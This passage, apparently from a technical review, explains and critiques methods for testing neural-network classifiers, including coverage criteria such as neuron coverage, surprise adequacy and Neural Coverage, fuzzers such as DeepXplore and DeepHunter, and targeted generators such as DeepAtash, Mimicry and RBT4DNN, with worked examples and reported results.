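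The last exception is systems that combine networks with ordinary code. In a driving system, a network might label an object as a pedestrian, and code might then decide whether to brake based on the label, the speed and the last few frames. A wrong label in one frame may do no harm if the code waits for the labels to agree across three frames. The car may also fail to brake even when every label is right. The margin of a single image therefore doesn't measure how close the system is to failing. The code also has branches, which can block the gradient, and supporters of directed testing agree that diversity measures may suit such systems better.

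## The case for coverage: searching for failures nobody has named

Suppose a digit classifier misreads digits drawn with a pen that skips. A directed search that starts from clean digits and changes each pixel by up to 0.01 cannot create a gap in a stroke, so it will miss this problem however well it follows the gradient. Checking the margin on a digit with gaps would reveal the error immediately, but someone has to think of trying such a digit. The main argument for coverage-driven testing is that a tester can aim only at failures, or kinds of input, that somebody has already imagined.

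In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) make the argument for safety-critical systems. They cite a Tesla on autopilot that crashed because it failed to recognise a white trailer against a bright sky, and note that Tesla's test set contained no such case. Using their tool, also called DeepXplore, they found a driving model that correctly steered left for one image but steered right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version.

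Supporters of coverage also worry about repetition, because a search that only raises the margin might return 1,000 misread 3s that all come from one fault in the training data. Pei and colleagues consider the number of errors a poor measure of test quality for images, because anyone can produce more errors by making tiny changes to an image that the model already misclassifies.

Directed testing also makes it hard to decide when to stop, because a tester whose search finds nothing for a day doesn't know what the search left untried. Accuracy on a fixed test set has a similar weakness. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) argues that accuracy depends on how representative the test data are and ignores what happens inside the network. The paper calls for an equivalent of the code coverage report, which lists the lines that no test has run.

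### Support from outside neural networks

Evolutionary computation supplies the best-known evidence that a search can do better without a target. Programs in this field breed candidate solutions over many generations, usually keeping those that score best on an objective. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, dropped the objective and kept the candidates that behaved least like earlier ones:

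novelty = average distance to the k most similar behaviours so far

In one task, Lehman and Stanley evolved a controller to steer a robot through a maze, and defined the robot's behaviour as its final position. An objective such as "finish near the exit" favours robots that drive into a dead end beside the exit, and eliminates those that set off on the long way round. Researchers call this deception. Novelty search stops rewarding the dead end after a few robots have been there. They found that it did significantly better than objective-based search in the maze and in a task where a two-legged robot learns to walk. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious an objective is, the less informative its gradient becomes.

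Later results suggest that some direction still helps. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), novelty search guided by a person did three to four times better than novelty search alone on the same mazes. In *Novelty search employed into the development of cancer treatment simulations* (2020), an ordinary genetic algorithm beat a hybrid of novelty and objective over a short run of ten steps.

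The analogy with classifiers is also loose. Deception requires a misleading objective, and the margin seldom misleads a search over small pixel changes, since gradient attacks succeed against ordinary models on almost every image. Rotations are a better match because gradient searches get stuck on them. Another difference is that novelty search compares what the robots do, whereas most coverage criteria for networks compare activity inside the model, and very different patterns of activity can produce the same label.

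Marcel Böhme, one of AFLGo's developers, takes on the stopping problem by treating testing as species discovery. An ecologist who keeps catching familiar butterflies can infer that few species remain, and a tester can do the same with branches of a program or patterns of activity in a network. A standard estimate from ecology is:

chance that the next input shows a new species ≈ species seen exactly once / inputs so far

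If 10,000 random images trigger 300 patterns of activity, and 20 of those patterns appear only once, the chance that the next image triggers a new pattern is about 20 / 10,000, or 0.2%. A new kind of failure would count as a new pattern if the tester's categories are fine enough to separate it from correct runs. In that case, the estimate is also a rough upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals such a failure. Having this limit is an advantage over a directed search that finds nothing. But the formula assumes that the inputs come at random from a fixed source, and a fuzzer that favours certain seeds breaks that assumption.

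The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 applies similar thinking to hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken, such as a camera system misjudging a scene. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can test known hazardous scenarios directly, but they need to search for unknown ones, through methods such as long road trials and randomised simulations, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard is good support for looking beyond named failures but much weaker support for counting neurons, because its scenarios consist of roads, weather and traffic, which people can describe and recognise.

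### Counting neurons

Pei and colleagues introduced the first coverage criterion for neural networks:

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold / all neurons

Ten random inputs ran all the code in every model tested, but they activated at most about a third of the neurons in any model, and under 2% in the large photograph classifiers. Neuron activity is also somewhat related to what an image contains. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared about 46.

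Neuron coverage treats an activation just above the threshold the same as one ten times larger. Ma and colleagues proposed finer criteria based on the range of outputs that each neuron produces on the training data. They divide this range into k equal sections:

k-multisection coverage = sections that the tests reach / (k × number of neurons)

Outputs outside the range get a criterion of their own:

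boundary coverage = (neurons pushed above their range + neurons pushed below it) / (2 × number of neurons)

A tiny network shows how the three measures differ. Its two inputs, each between 0 and 1, are the brightness of the left and right halves of an image. Neuron A adds them. Neuron B gives left minus right and neuron C gives right minus left, with zero in place of any negative result. Suppose the training images produced outputs from 0 to 1.6 for A and from 0 to 0.8 for B and C. With a threshold of 0.25 and k = 4, coverage grows as follows when a tester runs four images in turn:

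| Image (left, right) | A | B | C | Neuron coverage | 4-section coverage | Boundary coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 67% | 25% | 0% |
| (0.7, 0.2) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| (0.1, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| (1.0, 0.9) | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 17% |

The second image covers one more section, because A moves from the second quarter of its range to the third. The third image completes neuron coverage, so the fourth image can't raise it, even though that image is brighter than anything in the training data. The fourth image does raise boundary coverage, but boundary coverage can never pass 50% in this network, because no neuron can output less than zero.

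Ma and colleagues found that standard test sets mostly exercise the neurons of real models within their ordinary range. When they divided each neuron's range in a small digit classifier into 1,000 sections (k = 1,000), the 10,000 standard test digits reached 68.5% of the sections but only 8.6% of the boundary regions outside that range.

All three measures assess each neuron separately, which undermines an example that Pei and colleagues use to motivate coverage. They imagine a model that sorts faces from cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. The model might mistake a clown's red nose for a car, and random tests would probably never include a clown. But an ordinary face and a red car would be enough to cover both neurons, so adding the clown to the tests would not increase neuron coverage.

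To capture combinations of active neurons, Ma and colleagues also record which k neurons are most active in each layer and count the distinct patterns. This measure can have the opposite problem, with almost every input producing a new pattern. On one large photograph classifier, 5,000 test images produced 4,999 patterns even with k = 1.

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes stricter criteria, similar to the aviation rule that each part of a condition must be tested separately. One of them requires, for each pair of neurons in adjacent layers, two inputs between which both neurons change sign while all the others in the first neuron's layer keep theirs. This takes more tests than neuron coverage, and the number of neuron pairs makes it impractical for large modern networks.

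### Measuring surprise

In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) argue that counting activated neurons reveals little about any single input. Some images naturally activate more neurons than others, and it isn't clear why that should make them better tests. The researchers instead measure how much the activity caused by an input differs from the activity caused by the training data.

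They do this in two ways. For likelihood-based surprise, the tester estimates how common the input's pattern of activity is among the training patterns, and takes minus the logarithm of that density. Distance-based surprise applies only to classifiers:

surprise = distance from the input to its nearest training neighbour in the same class / distance from that neighbour to the nearest training example in another class

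The distances are between lists of neuron outputs, and "class" means the class that the model predicts. Suppose the tiny network has two training images. One has outputs (0.8, 0.4, 0), and the model classifies it as "left brighter". The other has outputs (0.8, 0, 0.4), and the model classifies it as "right brighter". The two are 0.57 apart. The test image (0.7, 0.2) has outputs (0.9, 0.5, 0), which are 0.14 from the "left" example, so its surprise is 0.14 divided by 0.57, or 0.25. The very bright image (1.0, 0.9) is 1.14 from the same example and has a surprise of about 2.0.

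To measure surprise coverage, a tester divides the range of surprise values from zero to an upper bound U into equal buckets and calculates the share of buckets that the tests reach. The four images in the table have surprises of 0.25, 0.25, 0.56 and 2.02. With U = 2.5 and five buckets, they reach three buckets, so coverage is 60%. If the tester lowers U to 1.5 and keeps five buckets, the brightest image, at 2.02, is out of range and coverage falls to 40%.

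The tester has to choose the upper limit U, because surprise has no maximum value. A photograph of a traffic sign would have a very high surprise score for an animal classifier, but nobody needs to know how the classifier labels it. Kim, Feldt and Yoo recommend tests that are surprising but not too surprising, and they leave the limit to the tester. Their distance-based coverage measure also resembles directed testing, since they designed it to give high scores to inputs near the boundary between classes.

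### DeepXplore: disagreement plus coverage

DeepXplore gets by without labels by comparing several models that do the same job. If two of them disagree about an image, at least one is wrong. The search works like this:

1. Take a seed that all the models assign to the same class c, and choose one of the models at random.
2. Choose at random a neuron that no test has activated yet.
3. Use the gradient to change the image so that the joint objective below rises. The user can restrict the changes, for example to making the whole image lighter or darker.
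4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with a fresh choice of neuron each time, until the models disagree. Then save the image, update the record of activated neurons and take the next seed.

joint objective = other models' probabilities for c − λ₁ × chosen model's probability for c + λ₂ × output of the inactive neuron

The first two terms push the chosen model away from the others, and the third rewards new activity. With λ₂ = 0, DeepXplore is a directed search for disagreement. DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage, and it combined coverage with a failure target from the start. Pei and colleagues argue that thorough testing needs both. They say that searching only for coverage may produce few errors, and searching only for disagreement may keep producing the same one.

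DeepXplore tests whether rewarding neuron coverage produces more diverse images by comparing runs on 2,000 digits with λ₂, the weight on coverage, set to 0 and then to 1. It repeats the comparison three times and measures diversity as the average pixel distance between the new images and their seeds.

| Run | Diversity, λ₂ = 0 | Diversity, λ₂ = 1 | Disagreements, λ₂ = 0 | Disagreements, λ₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
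| 1 | 237.9 | 283.3 | 871 | 776 |
| 2 | 194.6 | 253.2 | 789 | 680 |
| 3 | 170.8 | 182.7 | 734 | 658 |

Adding coverage reduced the number of disagreements found by between 10% and 14%. Pei and colleagues consider that loss acceptable for the sake of variety, but their measure doesn't show that the images are varied, because it records how far each image moved from its seed and not how much the images differ from one another. A thousand images that all moved a long way in the same direction would get a high score. Neuron coverage rose by only about one percentage point in each run.

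DeepXplore also misses some errors because its oracle relies on disagreement between models. If all the models make the same mistake, DeepXplore doesn't detect it. It also has difficulty finding inputs on which very similar models disagree. When the training sets of two digit classifiers differed by a single image, it found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

### DeepHunter: the fuzzing loop for networks

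*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) adapted AFL's loop to networks more directly. It keeps a pool of batches instead of single seeds because a network can process many images at once.

1. Pick a batch, favouring those that DeepHunter has fuzzed least, and sample some images from it.
2. Give more mutants to images that have changed less so far, since they have more room to change.
3. Make each mutant by altering contrast, brightness, blur or noise, or by shifting, scaling, shearing or rotating the image.
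4. Discard any mutant that has changed too much.
5. Save a mutant as a failure if the model's answer is wrong. Put the others in a new batch.
6. Add the new batch to the pool if it raises coverage.

Step 4 replaces a manual check that each image still shows the same thing. DeepHunter allows only one shift, scaling, shear or rotation in an image's history, because several in a row could make the image meaningless. Other changes can accumulate within a limit. If they affect only a small share of the pixels, those pixels may change by any amount. Otherwise, no pixel may change by more than a set fraction of the full brightness range.

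DeepHunter leaves failures out of the pool and builds only on images that the model still gets right, relying on new activity in the model to find errors. A directed search would instead keep working on the images that came closest to making the model fail.

DeepHunter lets the tester choose among six coverage criteria, and the choice can determine whether it finds errors. Over 24 hours on seven models, it raised average k-multisection coverage from 28.8% to 75.8% and boundary coverage from 0.4% to 10.8%, but neuron coverage only from 28.3% to 33.9%. On one photograph classifier, ResNet-20, neuron coverage stopped rising after 24 batches. The pool then stopped growing, so every new image was only one mutation away from one already in the pool, and DeepHunter found no errors. With k-multisection coverage, it found about 7,000 errors on the same model.

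### Neural Coverage

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argue that the older criteria rest on a mistaken view of neurons. Unlike lines of code, which each do their own job, the neurons in a layer work together, and their outputs vary continuously instead of switching on and off. They set out eight requirements for a better criterion. It should describe continuous outputs, correlations between neurons, the distribution of a layer's outputs and the density of that distribution. It should also be able to use training data, run as fast matrix operations, update with little computation for each new input and need no settings from the user.

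Their answer is Neural Coverage, or NLC, which uses the covariance between neurons. The covariance of two neurons is positive if their outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, a measure of how widely its output spreads. For a layer of m neurons:

layer score = sum of the absolute covariances over all m × m pairs / m²

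NLC is the sum of the layer scores. In the tiny network, it is 0.031 for the first three images, and adding the very bright fourth image raises it to 0.059. The fourth image didn't change neuron coverage or 4-section coverage.

Yuan and colleagues tested NLC as a guide for a fuzzer that started from 1,000 test images and stopped after 10,000 rounds or six hours. The table shows some results for ResNet-50, a common image classifier. "Kept" is the number of mutants the fuzzer added to its pool, and "classes" is the number of different wrong labels among the errors.

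| Guide | CIFAR-10: errors / kept | Classes (of 10) | ImageNet: errors / kept | Classes (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 4,730 / 10,000 | 10 | 6,448 / 10,000 | 595 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 10 | 3,309 / 4,157 | 672 |
| k-multisection | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Boundary | 8 / 10 | 4 | 5 / 6 | 4 |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 10 | 9,975 / 10,000 | 732 |

NLC produced the most errors and the widest range of wrong labels, which is what supporters of coverage hope for. However, the comparison with random mutation was unequal, because the random fuzzer kept its first mutant in every round while the guided ones could try up to 50. The guided fuzzers also allowed up to a fifth of an image's pixels to change by any amount, which could hide the object in some photographs. The fuzzer guided by k-multisection coverage kept no mutants here, although DeepHunter had found thousands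 of errors with the same criterion, so the results must depend heavily on how each team built its fuzzer.

### The 2026 review of NLC

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question whether NLC measures coverage. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped develop a rival criterion, surprise coverage, but readers can check the paper's main objection by hand.

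Coverage should never fall when a tester adds tests, because new tests can't undo what earlier ones exercised. The variance of a neuron's outputs can fall, though. If a neuron outputs +10 on one test and −10 on another, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger suite includes every test in the smaller one.

Yuan and colleagues knew about this, so their method ignores any input that would lower the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the method discards the other two and the score stays at 100. If +5 and −5 come first, it keeps all four and the score ends at 62.5. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times to measure this effect. The gap between the highest and lowest scores ranged from 0.8% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 7.5% to 10.42% on ImageNet. A gap of that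 size would hardly affect a fuzzer, but it could reverse a close comparison between two test suites.

NLC also has no upper bound. A tester with a score of 400 can't tell whether that is nearly everything or almost nothing, what remains untested, or when to stop. Yuan and colleagues defend not setting a maximum because nobody can yet rid networks of wrong predictions, and they advise developers to push the score as high as they can. They also argue that criteria with a maximum can reach it far too early. At a threshold of 0.2, the CIFAR-10 training images alone bring ResNet's neuron coverage to 100%, after which it can't guide any further tests. Both criticisms are right, so neither kind of criterion provides the promised stopping rule.

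Other objections concern the arithmetic. Adding up absolute covariances discards their structure, as the reviewers show with two layers of three neurons each. Every neuron has a variance of 4. In one layer, the second neuron has a covariance of 1 with each of the other two. In the other layer, the only nonzero covariance is 2, between the first and third neurons. The entries of each covariance matrix add up to 16, so NLC doesn't distinguish between the layers.

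A bigger problem is that the last layer dominates the sum over layers. It contributed more than 89% of the total in every case that Kim, Humbatova and colleagues examined. In these classifiers, the last layer produces the logits, so NLC seems to measure mainly how widely the model's outputs vary, and much less how thoroughly the tests have exercised its hidden layers. This may partly explain why NLC guides a fuzzer to errors so well.

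The reviewers also reject one of the experiments that favoured NLC. Yuan and colleagues compared the 10,000 real test images with suites made by adding faint noise to 100 of them, and assumed that a good criterion must rank the real images highest. NLC did so, but many older criteria did not. On CIFAR-10, for example, the real images added 8.9% to ResNet's 10-section coverage, while 10,000 noisy copies added 40%. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues object that diversity is not the same as coverage, because a suite of very different, unusual inputs would be diverse and still leave most ordinary cases untested. They also show that the ranking by diversity depends on the measure, since noisy copies of 100 well-chosen images produced almost the same overall activity as the full test set.

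They are right about the distinction, but the result should still worry supporters of the older criteria. Few testers would prefer 10,000 grainy copies of 100 photographs to 10,000 different photographs, and a criterion that scores the copies higher is a poor guide to what a suite has left untried.

A similar dispute concerns images that a tester has altered to push the model towards a wrong answer, but that the model still labels as before. Yuan and colleagues assumed that 1,000 such images should score lower than the full test set because they cause no errors. The reviewers made 101 damaged versions of a model and counted how many of them each kind of test suite exposed. The altered images exposed 46 and ordinary test images exposed 44. This result casts doubt on the assumption, but the difference is too small to show that the altered images are better.

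Kim, Humbatova and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume that the outputs fill. The determinant is 56 for one of the three-neuron layers and 48 for the other, so it distinguishes them. The researchers admit that it takes longer to compute and would not solve the problems of order and upper bound. It is also zero whenever a layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests, or contains even one neuron whose output never changes. Large networks will often meet one of these conditions.

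Their other suggestions are easier to adopt. Developers could report coverage for each layer separately, as code coverage tools do for each file. Researchers could compare criteria on a series of test suites, each containing the one before, so that it is clear which suite is more thorough. They could also judge criteria by the real or planted faults that the resulting tests expose. The reviewers accept that NLC can help guide automatic test generation and consider the fuzzing experiment properly designed.

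### Coverage-guided testing in 2025

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers published between October 2017 and April 2025. Researchers now use coverage to generate new inputs, decide which unlabelled inputs are worth paying people to label, and judge whether a test suite is thorough enough. Some combine the first two uses by choosing a small suite for its coverage and then mutating its inputs.

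The typical loop ends when coverage reaches a chosen level or the computing budget runs out. An unbounded measure such as NLC has no natural level to choose, so in practice the loop runs until the budget is used up.

Coverage-driven testing is based on the idea that reaching more of a model's behaviour makes errors more likely to turn up. Guo and colleagues describe this as an underlying assumption, and after eight years of research they still list the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. They also call for standard benchmarks, because the papers they reviewed evaluate their methods so differently.

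## Aiming at a chosen class, feature range or requirement

A directed search can find many misclassified digits without showing how well the model classifies thin digits that lean to the right, which may be what its users write. Some researchers therefore consider "any misclassification" too broad a target. They suggest that the tester choose a narrower condition, such as a range of slants, a pair of similar classes or a written safety rule, and search for varied failures of that kind.

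This third view combines elements of the other two. The tools search for wrong answers, as in directed testing, and several also use a diversity measure to avoid returning the same failure repeatedly. But they look for variety only inside the region the tester chose. Describing that region to a computer is the hard part, and the techniques differ mainly in how they do it.

### A target cell on a feature map

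*DeepAtash* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023) addresses a problem that appears after release, when users send inputs with features that were rare in the training data. The tool of the same name lets the tester select those features on a feature map.

A feature map is a grid whose axes are properties that people can understand and a program can measure. For handwritten digits, Zohdinasab and colleagues use brightness (the number of light pixels), orientation (the slope of a line fitted through the digit) and "moves" (the total distance between consecutive sections of the digit). Each cell covers a range of values on each axis, so one cell might hold thin digits that lean right. The tester places many inputs on the map and shades each cell by the share of its inputs that the model gets wrong. In one example map, the dark cells contain digits that lean left and thin digits that lean right.

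The tester then chooses a target cell, and DeepAtash searches for failures in it:

1. Take 100 existing inputs as seeds.
2. Mutate each one. DeepAtash stores a digit as a set of curves and moves one of the points that control their shape.
3. Reject any mutant that has moved too far from its seed, because it may no longer show the same digit.
4. Score the old and new inputs on the three measures below and keep the best 100.
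5. Save inputs that fall in the target cell or next to it in an archive, replace some of the worst inputs with fresh seeds, and go back to step 2.
6. When time runs out, discard the archived inputs that the model gets right.

The first measure is the distance to the target cell, counted in cells. For each feature, DeepAtash takes the amount by which the input misses the target range, divides it by the width of the range and rounds up. It then adds the results. Suppose the target cell covers 2 to 6 on the first feature and 6 to 8 on the second, and an input has the values 8 and 3:

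distance = (8 − 6) / 4 rounded up + (6 − 3) / 2 rounded up = 1 + 2 = 3

The second measure, closeness to failure, is the model's confidence in the right class minus its highest confidence in any other class. A negative value therefore means a wrong answer. This measure is the margin with its sign reversed, calculated from probabilities instead of logits.

The third is the distance to the most similar input already in the archive. A new 5 that is almost identical to a stored one scores close to zero, even if it is a failure in the right cell. Zohdinasab and colleagues measured this distance between raw inputs, between heatmaps of the parts of each input that influenced the model's answer, and between compressed descriptions produced by a second model. The compressed descriptions worked best overall. The heatmaps did poorly, perhaps because computing them used up search time.

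DeepAtash keeps the three scores separate. In its best configuration, it ranks one input above another if the first is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. When the archive is full, DeepAtash admits a new input if it is nearer to the target cell than the worst stored input. If the two are equally near, DeepAtash compares their closeness to failure, and then variety if they tie on that too.

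### How well DeepAtash hits its target

Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepAtash with DeepHyperion, which uses the same mutations but is designed to fill the whole feature map. They tested a digit classifier and a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. For reviews, the features were the numbers of positive words, negative words and verbs, and the mutations included replacing words with synonyms and repeating sentences. Each tool had ten one-hour runs for each of 18 target cells.

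DeepAtash found an average of 16.0 failures inside the target cell for digits and 19.5 for reviews, about 12 times as many as DeepHyperion's 1.4 and 1.7. The paper's headline figure of up to 29 times as many matches one of the review cells, where the averages were 32.0 and 1.1.

However, the choice of cells favoured DeepAtash. Zohdinasab and colleagues picked cells where DeepHyperion had produced fewer inputs than average or none at all, and they didn't count the failures that DeepHyperion found elsewhere during the same hour. The result is good evidence that aiming helps a tester reach a neglected region, but not much evidence about which tool finds more failures in total. Even in this comparison, DeepHyperion found more failures in one of the digit cells, 2.4 against DeepAtash's 1.2.

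They then trained the models further on half of the generated inputs, together with the original training data, and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on that half rose from 0% to about 99%. It had to start at 0% because DeepAtash keeps only inputs that the model gets wrong. The more useful finding is that the extra training didn't reduce accuracy on the original test sets, which rose slightly, from 99.1% to 99.2% for digits and from 88.2% to 89.6% for reviews.

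The rise to 99% may also overstate how much the models learned about the chosen features. All the digit seeds were 5s and all the review seeds were positive, so the digit classifier could have done well on the held-out half by labelling every odd shape a 5. Testing it on 3s and 6s with the same slant and brightness would have shown whether it was doing this.

DeepAtash also needs a way to edit inputs meaningfully. Moving control points works for pen strokes and swapping synonyms for reviews, but photographs have no control points.

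### Image generators as a source of tests

For photographs, testers can use a generative model, which learns from existing images how to turn a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a new image. Changing one pixel of a dog photograph only adds a speck, but a small change to its latent vector might turn the dog's head. A search can therefore mutate latent vectors and use the generator to convert them into images.

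Three kinds of generator are common. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has one network that compresses an image into a latent vector and another that rebuilds the image from it. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step, often guided by a written prompt.

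In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same search with all three models. They generated 100 starting images with each model and kept those that the classifier under test labelled correctly. Starting from each of these, the search mutated latent vectors for up to 250 rounds and stopped at the first misclassification. They recruited 364 people to judge the failures, with two people per image.

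The table shows how many of the 100 starting images led to a failure that people recognised and that still showed the original class. These figures are for the larger of two mutation sizes.

| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| House numbers | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| ImageNet pizzas | 15 | 44 | 63 |

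Simple generators did better on digits, and diffusion models did better on photographs. At this mutation size, every generator made the classifier fail on about 97% or more of the usable starting images, so the losses came from the images the generators produced. For house numbers, the diffusion model produced 95 failures, but both judges recognised a house number in only 22 of them, and only 4 still showed the original digit. For teddy bears, the classifier recognised only 14 of the VAE's 100 starting images.

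The generators also differ in how long they take to train and to produce images. The VAE for digits trained in six minutes and generated an image in under a millisecond, while the diffusion models took one to two seconds per image. The GAN for ImageNet took 15 days to train. Maryam and colleagues adapted an existing diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, instead of training one from scratch. Adapting it for ImageNet took half an hour because they covered only two of the thousand classes.

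*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) introduces HyNeA, a method designed to give testers control over a diffusion model. It adapts the generator separately for each test instance, so testers don't have to assemble a special dataset or retrain a large model.

### Aiming between two classes

Testers of ordinary software often try values at the edges of what a program accepts. For a function that takes an integer, they might try the smallest and largest allowed values, their neighbours and a value in the middle. An image classifier has no list of edge values, but it has boundaries between classes, where it gives two classes the same probability.

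Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, built a tool called Mimicry that looks for these boundaries. It uses StyleGAN, a GAN whose latent vector has separate layers. In one version, the first three layers control the overall shape, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the rest mostly control colour. Mimicry works as follows:

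1. The tester chooses a class, such as 5. Mimicry generates images of a 5 until the classifier labels one correctly.
2. It looks up the classifier's second choice for that image, such as 6, and generates a 6.
3. It blends the two latent vectors with a separate weight for each layer. A weight of 0.7 takes 70% of that layer from the 5 and 30% from the 6.
4. It draws the blended image, runs the classifier and scores how evenly the two classes are balanced.
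5. An evolutionary search adjusts the weights and repeats steps 3 and 4. If a different class becomes the second choice, that class becomes the new target.

With p₅ and p₆ for the two probabilities, the score in step 4 is:

imbalance = |p₅ − p₆| / (p₅ + p₆)

A lower score is better. If the classifier gives the 5 a probability of 70% and the 6 a probability of 20%, the imbalance is 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.56. A blend that gets 46% and 44% has an imbalance of 0.02. Dividing by the sum raises the score of images that look like neither class. Probabilities of 10% and 8% are also two points apart, but their imbalance is 0.11.

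A second score rewards blending weights that differ from those already tried, though varied weights don't guarantee varied images.

Mimicry's aim is narrower than finding any misclassification, and slightly different, because its ideal result is a tie between two classes. Some of its images therefore fall just on the correct side of the boundary and are not failures. The tester chooses only one of the two classes, and the other is the class the classifier ranks second.

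Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with two tools that look for boundaries without a target class. DeepJanus moves the control points of an outline, much as DeepAtash does, to find pairs of similar inputs that the classifier labels differently. Sinvad adds noise to the latent vectors of a VAE and recombines them. Each tool had to find ten images per class and could run the classifier up to 15,000 times for each image.

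Mimicry's images came closest to a tie on all five datasets, although its lead over Sinvad on handwritten digits wasn't statistically significant. In the table, an image has "escaped" if the original class is no longer among the classifier's top two, which means the search ended at the wrong boundary. "Valid" is the share of human judgements in which the assessor recognised any class from the dataset in the image. DeepJanus can't handle the last two datasets.

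| Dataset | Escaped: Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus | Valid: Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0% | 1% | 2% | 96.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| Clothing | 0% | 5% | 13% | 94.4% | 75.7% | 81.6% |
| House numbers | 1% | 23% | 28% | 86.5% | 67.3% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 30% | – | 80.3% | 58.9% | – |
| ImageNet (ten classes) | 7% | 59% | – | 71.1% | 70.7% | – |

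Mimicry stays at the intended boundary far more reliably, and its advantage is largest on the most complex images. The human ratings are weaker evidence because they cover only ten images per tool on each dataset, judged by about 20 people.

The ImageNet ratings are also worse than one would expect from the validity figure. Only 19% of judgements of Mimicry's images named the original class, and 6% named the rival. People usually saw something in the image, but neither of the two classes it was supposed to lie between. Sinvad did a little better on the original class, at 24%. Weißl and colleagues explain that Sinvad mostly blurs an existing photograph, so the object often remains visible, while Mimicry can create an object that nobody recognises.

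Mimicry is also slow. Per 15,000 classifier runs, it took about 80 seconds on the four simpler datasets and nearly seven minutes on ImageNet, compared with 3 to 8 seconds for Sinvad.

### From a written requirement to images

Developers of aircraft and medical devices have to trace their tests back to written requirements, so they need to know whether the system obeys a particular rule. A list of misclassified images or near ties doesn't help them much.

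*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) generates tests from rules of the form "if (precondition), then the model shall (postcondition)". One of its example rules is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front, and in the same lane, then the model shall not accelerate.

This rule is based on a section of the Virginia Driving Code that forbids following another vehicle too closely, but it is deliberately weaker than the law. Its ten-metre distance is shorter than any following distance the law is usually interpreted to allow, and it doesn't require the car to brake. A model that breaks the rule therefore also breaks the law, though one that obeys it may still drive badly.

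The rule also supplies the test oracle. Nobody has to label the correct speed for each generated image, since any positive acceleration is a failure. The difficulty is producing images that meet the precondition, and RBT4DNN does that in five steps:

1. The tester writes the rule using a fixed glossary of terms, such as "within 10 metres" and "in the same lane".
2. RBT4DNN labels the training images with the terms that apply to them. For driving scenes, a program reads them from a graph of the objects and their positions. For faces and animals, a second AI model answers yes-or-no questions about each image.
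3. It selects the training images that meet the precondition and uses them to fine-tune Flux, a model that generates images from text.
4. It prompts the fine-tuned generator with the precondition to make new images.
5. It runs the model under test on them and checks the postcondition.

Testers can't skip the fine-tuning in step 3. When the researchers gave the ordinary version of Flux the same precondition, it drew cars driving the wrong way and changed the height of the camera. They also tried fine-tuning one generator for all the rules together, but its images met the preconditions less often. RBT4DNN therefore needs a separate generator for each precondition, and fine-tuning each one takes 50 to 85 minutes on one powerful graphics processor.

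Mozumder and colleagues tested 19 rules for digits, faces and driving. According to classifiers trained to recognise the glossary terms, 91.9% of the images met the rules' preconditions. The tests produced failures for 17 of the rules, and the false positive rate was below 11.5% wherever people checked it.

That last figure is a share of all tests, not of the failures. One rule requires the car to accelerate if the light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. About 11% of its tests failed. When people examined 30 of these failures, every image contained a vehicle within 10 metres, so the rule didn't apply. The generator's training data included images with cars 16 to 25 metres ahead, and it hadn't learned to distinguish these distances from shorter ones. After the researchers removed those images, only one of 1,000 tests failed, and that was also a false alarm. The rule still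 counts towards the 17, although its tests revealed no fault in the driving model.

A second case showed a problem with the rule itself. The driving model very often broke the rule to slow down for a red or yellow light. In the failing images, the red light was far down the road, where a sensible driver might not brake yet. Mozumder and colleagues suggest adding a condition to the rule, such as "within 25 metres".

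The same method can test for large mistakes. If an animal has feathers, wings, a beak and two legs, an ImageNet classifier should give it one of its 59 bird labels. The classifier can mistake a goldfinch for a hen and still pass this test, but it fails if it labels the goldfinch as a dog. For this and three similar rules, three accurate classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests.

### Varying what the requirement leaves open

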